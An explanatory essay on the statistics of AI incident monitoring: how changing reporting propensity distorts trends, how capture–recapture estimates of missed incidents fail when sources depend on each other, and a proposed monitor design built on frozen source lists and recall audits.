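Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. The algebra is simple. If reporting propensity is the share of true events that end up in the record, then:

recorded events = reporting propensity × true events

Dividing the second period by the first gives:

recorded₂ / recorded₁ = (propensity₂ / propensity₁) × (true₂ / true₁)

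The recorded trend equals the true trend multiplied by the ratio of propensity between the two periods. If propensity is the same in both periods, that ratio is 1 and the recorded trend is correct, however low the propensity is.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True events | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Recorded, if propensity stays at 20% | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Recorded, if propensity doubles from 20% to 40% | 20 | 60 | 3 |

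The argument also applies only to errors that multiply the count. Suppose a monitor with a constant propensity of 20 percent also publishes 10 wrong entries every year. It would record 30 entries and then 40, a ratio of 1.33 instead of 1.5, even though its bias is stable.

Mengesha and colleagues attach the condition "assuming a fixed measurement protocol", and their own case shows why it matters. Matching entries rose sixfold in the AI Incident Database and almost tenfold in the OECD's monitor, while estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7. If that estimate is right, a harmful conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in the database in 2025 as in 2024, and nearly six times as likely to produce one in the OECD's monitor. These factors are rough because there are few entries. Still, anyone who assumed the bias was stable and used the raw entries would have concluded that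 harm per conversation was rising fast.

A fixed source list holds the monitor's own behaviour constant, but the sources can still change what they publish. Companies can start disclosing more, as Anthropic did in September 2026, and newspapers can lose interest in chatbot errors and cover lawsuits instead.

A source can keep its name and publishing schedule while the data behind it changes. Verizon's annual report on data breaches draws on incidents from police forces, insurers and security firms, and the mix of contributors varies from year to year. Between two editions, its count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while the count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall largely to noise and the changing contributors, and decline to classify the trend.

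Research on road accidents supports both the argument and its limit. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes a test in which Snow, Porter and Williams deleted more and more records of deer and moose collisions from a database and repeated their analysis each time. Their conclusions held until about 70 percent of the records were gone. According to the paper, however, this tolerance ends when a reporting rule changes. AI risk monitors should expect a break of this kind in their data in 2027, when New York's reporting law takes effect and California publishes its first annual summary.

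An overall chance of being recorded that looks stable can also hide opposing changes. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, estimated that the chance of a deadly incident at sea being recorded stayed about the same from 2014 to 2025. Their further analysis suggests that large incidents became more likely to be recorded, while incidents became smaller on average, and small ones are easier to miss. An AI monitor could likewise catch a larger share of serious incidents each year, while a growing number of minor ones keeps the share it catches overall flat. It would then report the trend in total incidents correctly but overstate the growth in serious ones.

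### Estimating the total from an overlap

Capture–recapture estimates how many events two sources have both missed. *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, by the human rights statisticians at HRDAG, traces the method to John Graunt in the 1600s, and ecologists use it to count animals. *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2016) explains it with fish in a pond. You catch some fish, mark them, put them back and cast the net again. If 40 percent of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of all the fish.

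With two monitors, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of events each one found, m the number both found and N the unknown total. If the monitors work independently, the first should have found the same share of the second's events as of all events:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Rearranging gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one monitor has 200 events, the other has 150, and 60 are in both. The estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. Together the monitors found 290 different events, so about 210 are missing from both.

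Small samples make this formula slightly too high. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version, which adds 1 to each number before calculating and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 497 here, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 417 to 576. That interval allows only for chance, and the method also depends on four assumptions:

- **Both sources cover the same population.** The OECD and the AI Incident Database define incidents differently, so an analyst has to apply one definition to both first.
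- **The analyst can match records reliably.** Overlooking 10 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 600. Unmerged duplicates, such as the OECD's dozen entries on the Hugging Face break-in, would also distort it.
- **The sources don't depend on each other.**
- **Every event has the same chance of getting into a given source.** A fatal car crash and a biased loan decision clearly don't.

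### Two monitors that read the same newspapers

Suppose that 500 incidents happen and newspapers report 250 of them. Two monitors read those newspapers. One picks up 80 percent of the reported incidents, or 200, and the other picks up 60 percent, or 150. Even if neither looks at the other's work, they will share about 120 (250 × 0.8 × 0.6). The formula then gives:

200 × 150 / 120 = 250

The analyst would estimate a total of 250 incidents, which is the number the newspapers reported but only half the true total of 500. Together, the monitors found 230 different incidents, so the analyst would conclude that they had missed only 20 when they had missed 270.

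Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If volunteers submit only stories that the other monitor lacks, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. With 15 shared events instead of 60, the estimate in the original example would be 2,000.

You can't tell from two lists alone whether this is happening. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which covers deaths at work in Norway, notes that nobody can directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case is equally likely to appear in them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that statisticians can model how the sources depend on each other.

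A third source doesn't always solve the problem. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied an attempt to count problem drug users in England from lists of people in treatment, under arrest and on probation. The three lists contained 192,551 people. Courts and police had sent some of them to treatment, so those people were on two lists only because one agency had referred them to another. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selected the one that gave 927,000, a total that experts considered impossible.

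AI incidents can pass between sources in the same way. For example, if Reuters reports a laboratory's disclosure, the OECD's monitor collects the story, and a volunteer submits it to the AI Incident Database, all three sources contain the incident because of one announcement.

### Has anyone tried it on AI incidents?

In *No News Is Good News*, Hendrix and Salehyan (2015) applied the method to reports of social conflict in Africa by two wire services, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. They estimated that the two together captured about 76 percent of all events, and a much larger share of the significant ones. The true share may well be lower than 76 percent, since both agencies are likely to miss events in places that foreign journalists rarely visit.

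Zens and Sigman needed only one database, the Missing Migrants Project, which names the sources for each incident. They sorted these sources into four types (international organisations, governments, charities and news media) and treated each type as a list. The database had 1,562 deadly incidents. Their model, which allows for some dependence between the lists, estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 had occurred, so the database had 53 to 72 percent of them. They warn that the model will underestimate the number of missing incidents if the media repeat other sources more than it allows for.

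Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. The obvious candidates for one are the three catalogues that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combines, but they all depend on news reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. According to the paper, these duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and aren't a random sample.

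Merging databases can also make it impossible to estimate coverage later. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accidents, had planned to estimate its coverage by capture–recapture against two global lists. It dropped the plan because it had already imported both lists, so the overlap would have reflected only the importing. An AI monitor that copies incidents from other databases should at least record where each one came from.

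Zens and Sigman's approach might transfer better. An analyst could sort the reports attached to each record in the AI Incident Database into company disclosures, legal documents, journalism and social media posts. Developers' logs and users' posts would make an even better pair, because they don't both depend on a journalist, but both ideas are only proposals. When sources tend to cover the same incidents, an analyst should first remove duplicates and wrong entries, and then treat the result as only a rough minimum.

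### A design that needs less correction

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by planning for them. Five practices would work well together: a frozen core list, a separate count for open searches, a log, a rule for admitting sources, and regular manual checks. People have used most of them separately, but the combination is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested on AI incidents.

Published trends use only the core list. Its maintainers freeze the sources, the filter, the model version and the definition of an incident for a year or more. The best evidence for this practice comes from conflict databases, where undocumented new sources made spikes hard to interpret.

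Editors run open searches alongside the core list to find incidents it misses, and they count those incidents separately. In this invented example, an editor spends part of March searching one country's local press.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core list | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Found only by open search | 12 | 15 | 38 |
| Total, if published as one number | 52 | 57 | 79 |

The single total rises by 39 percent in March, while the core count barely changes. The AI Incident Database's 15 cases from Kosovo are the clearest evidence for separating the two counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* does something similar with weak evidence, quarantining 52 leads that had no retrievable source and leaving them out of every statistic. No AI monitoring project appears to have tried keeping separate counts by how incidents were found.

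If searchers don't look at the core results first, the overlap between the core results and the search results also becomes somewhat more informative for capture–recapture. The overlap will still be too large if both rely on the press.

The log records each query, the index, the date, the results and every decision to merge two reports. The registry keeps such a record for all 602 of its original candidates, so other researchers can check how these became 487 records. A log also lets an analyst drop one source and recalculate. In the registry's main group of 336 records, 24 percent involved actual harm. Leaving out the largest source, which supplied 75 records and no cases of actual harm, raised that to 31 percent. Leaving out the ten largest raised it to 40 percent, a change large enough that the result reflects who publishes more than how often agents cause harm.

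A written rule for admitting sources prevents maintainers from adding one whenever it breaks a big story. That habit would favour sources at their busiest, and their output would probably fall afterwards. A monitor could admit new sources only on a fixed date, for example each January. It could then either code their earlier reports too, as conflict researchers do, or publish the old and new series side by side for a few months.

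Regular checks against a hand-built sample can show whether the monitor's recall has changed. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, had only one source and so couldn't use overlap between sources. It estimated what its model had missed partly by auditing reports the model hadn't flagged. People running an AI risk monitor can audit its discarded articles in the same way, and can read a few outlets in full to find articles its queries never returned.

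Dividing each period's count by its measured recall can correct a trend. If the count rises from 90 to 120 while measured recall rises from 60 to 80 percent, the best estimate is 150 incidents in both periods (90 / 0.6 and 120 / 0.8), so the whole rise comes from better collection. This corrects only for what the monitor does with published reports, so a change in how many incidents become public would remain in the trend.

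The checks also need to be large. If each check uses 30 hand-found incidents, measured recall can differ by about 25 percentage points between two checks by chance alone. Checks of this size can detect a broken scraper, but not a query that is slowly going out of date. Measuring recall to within five points would take around 370 incidents, so a small team would probably have to pool several checks before using them to adjust its figures.
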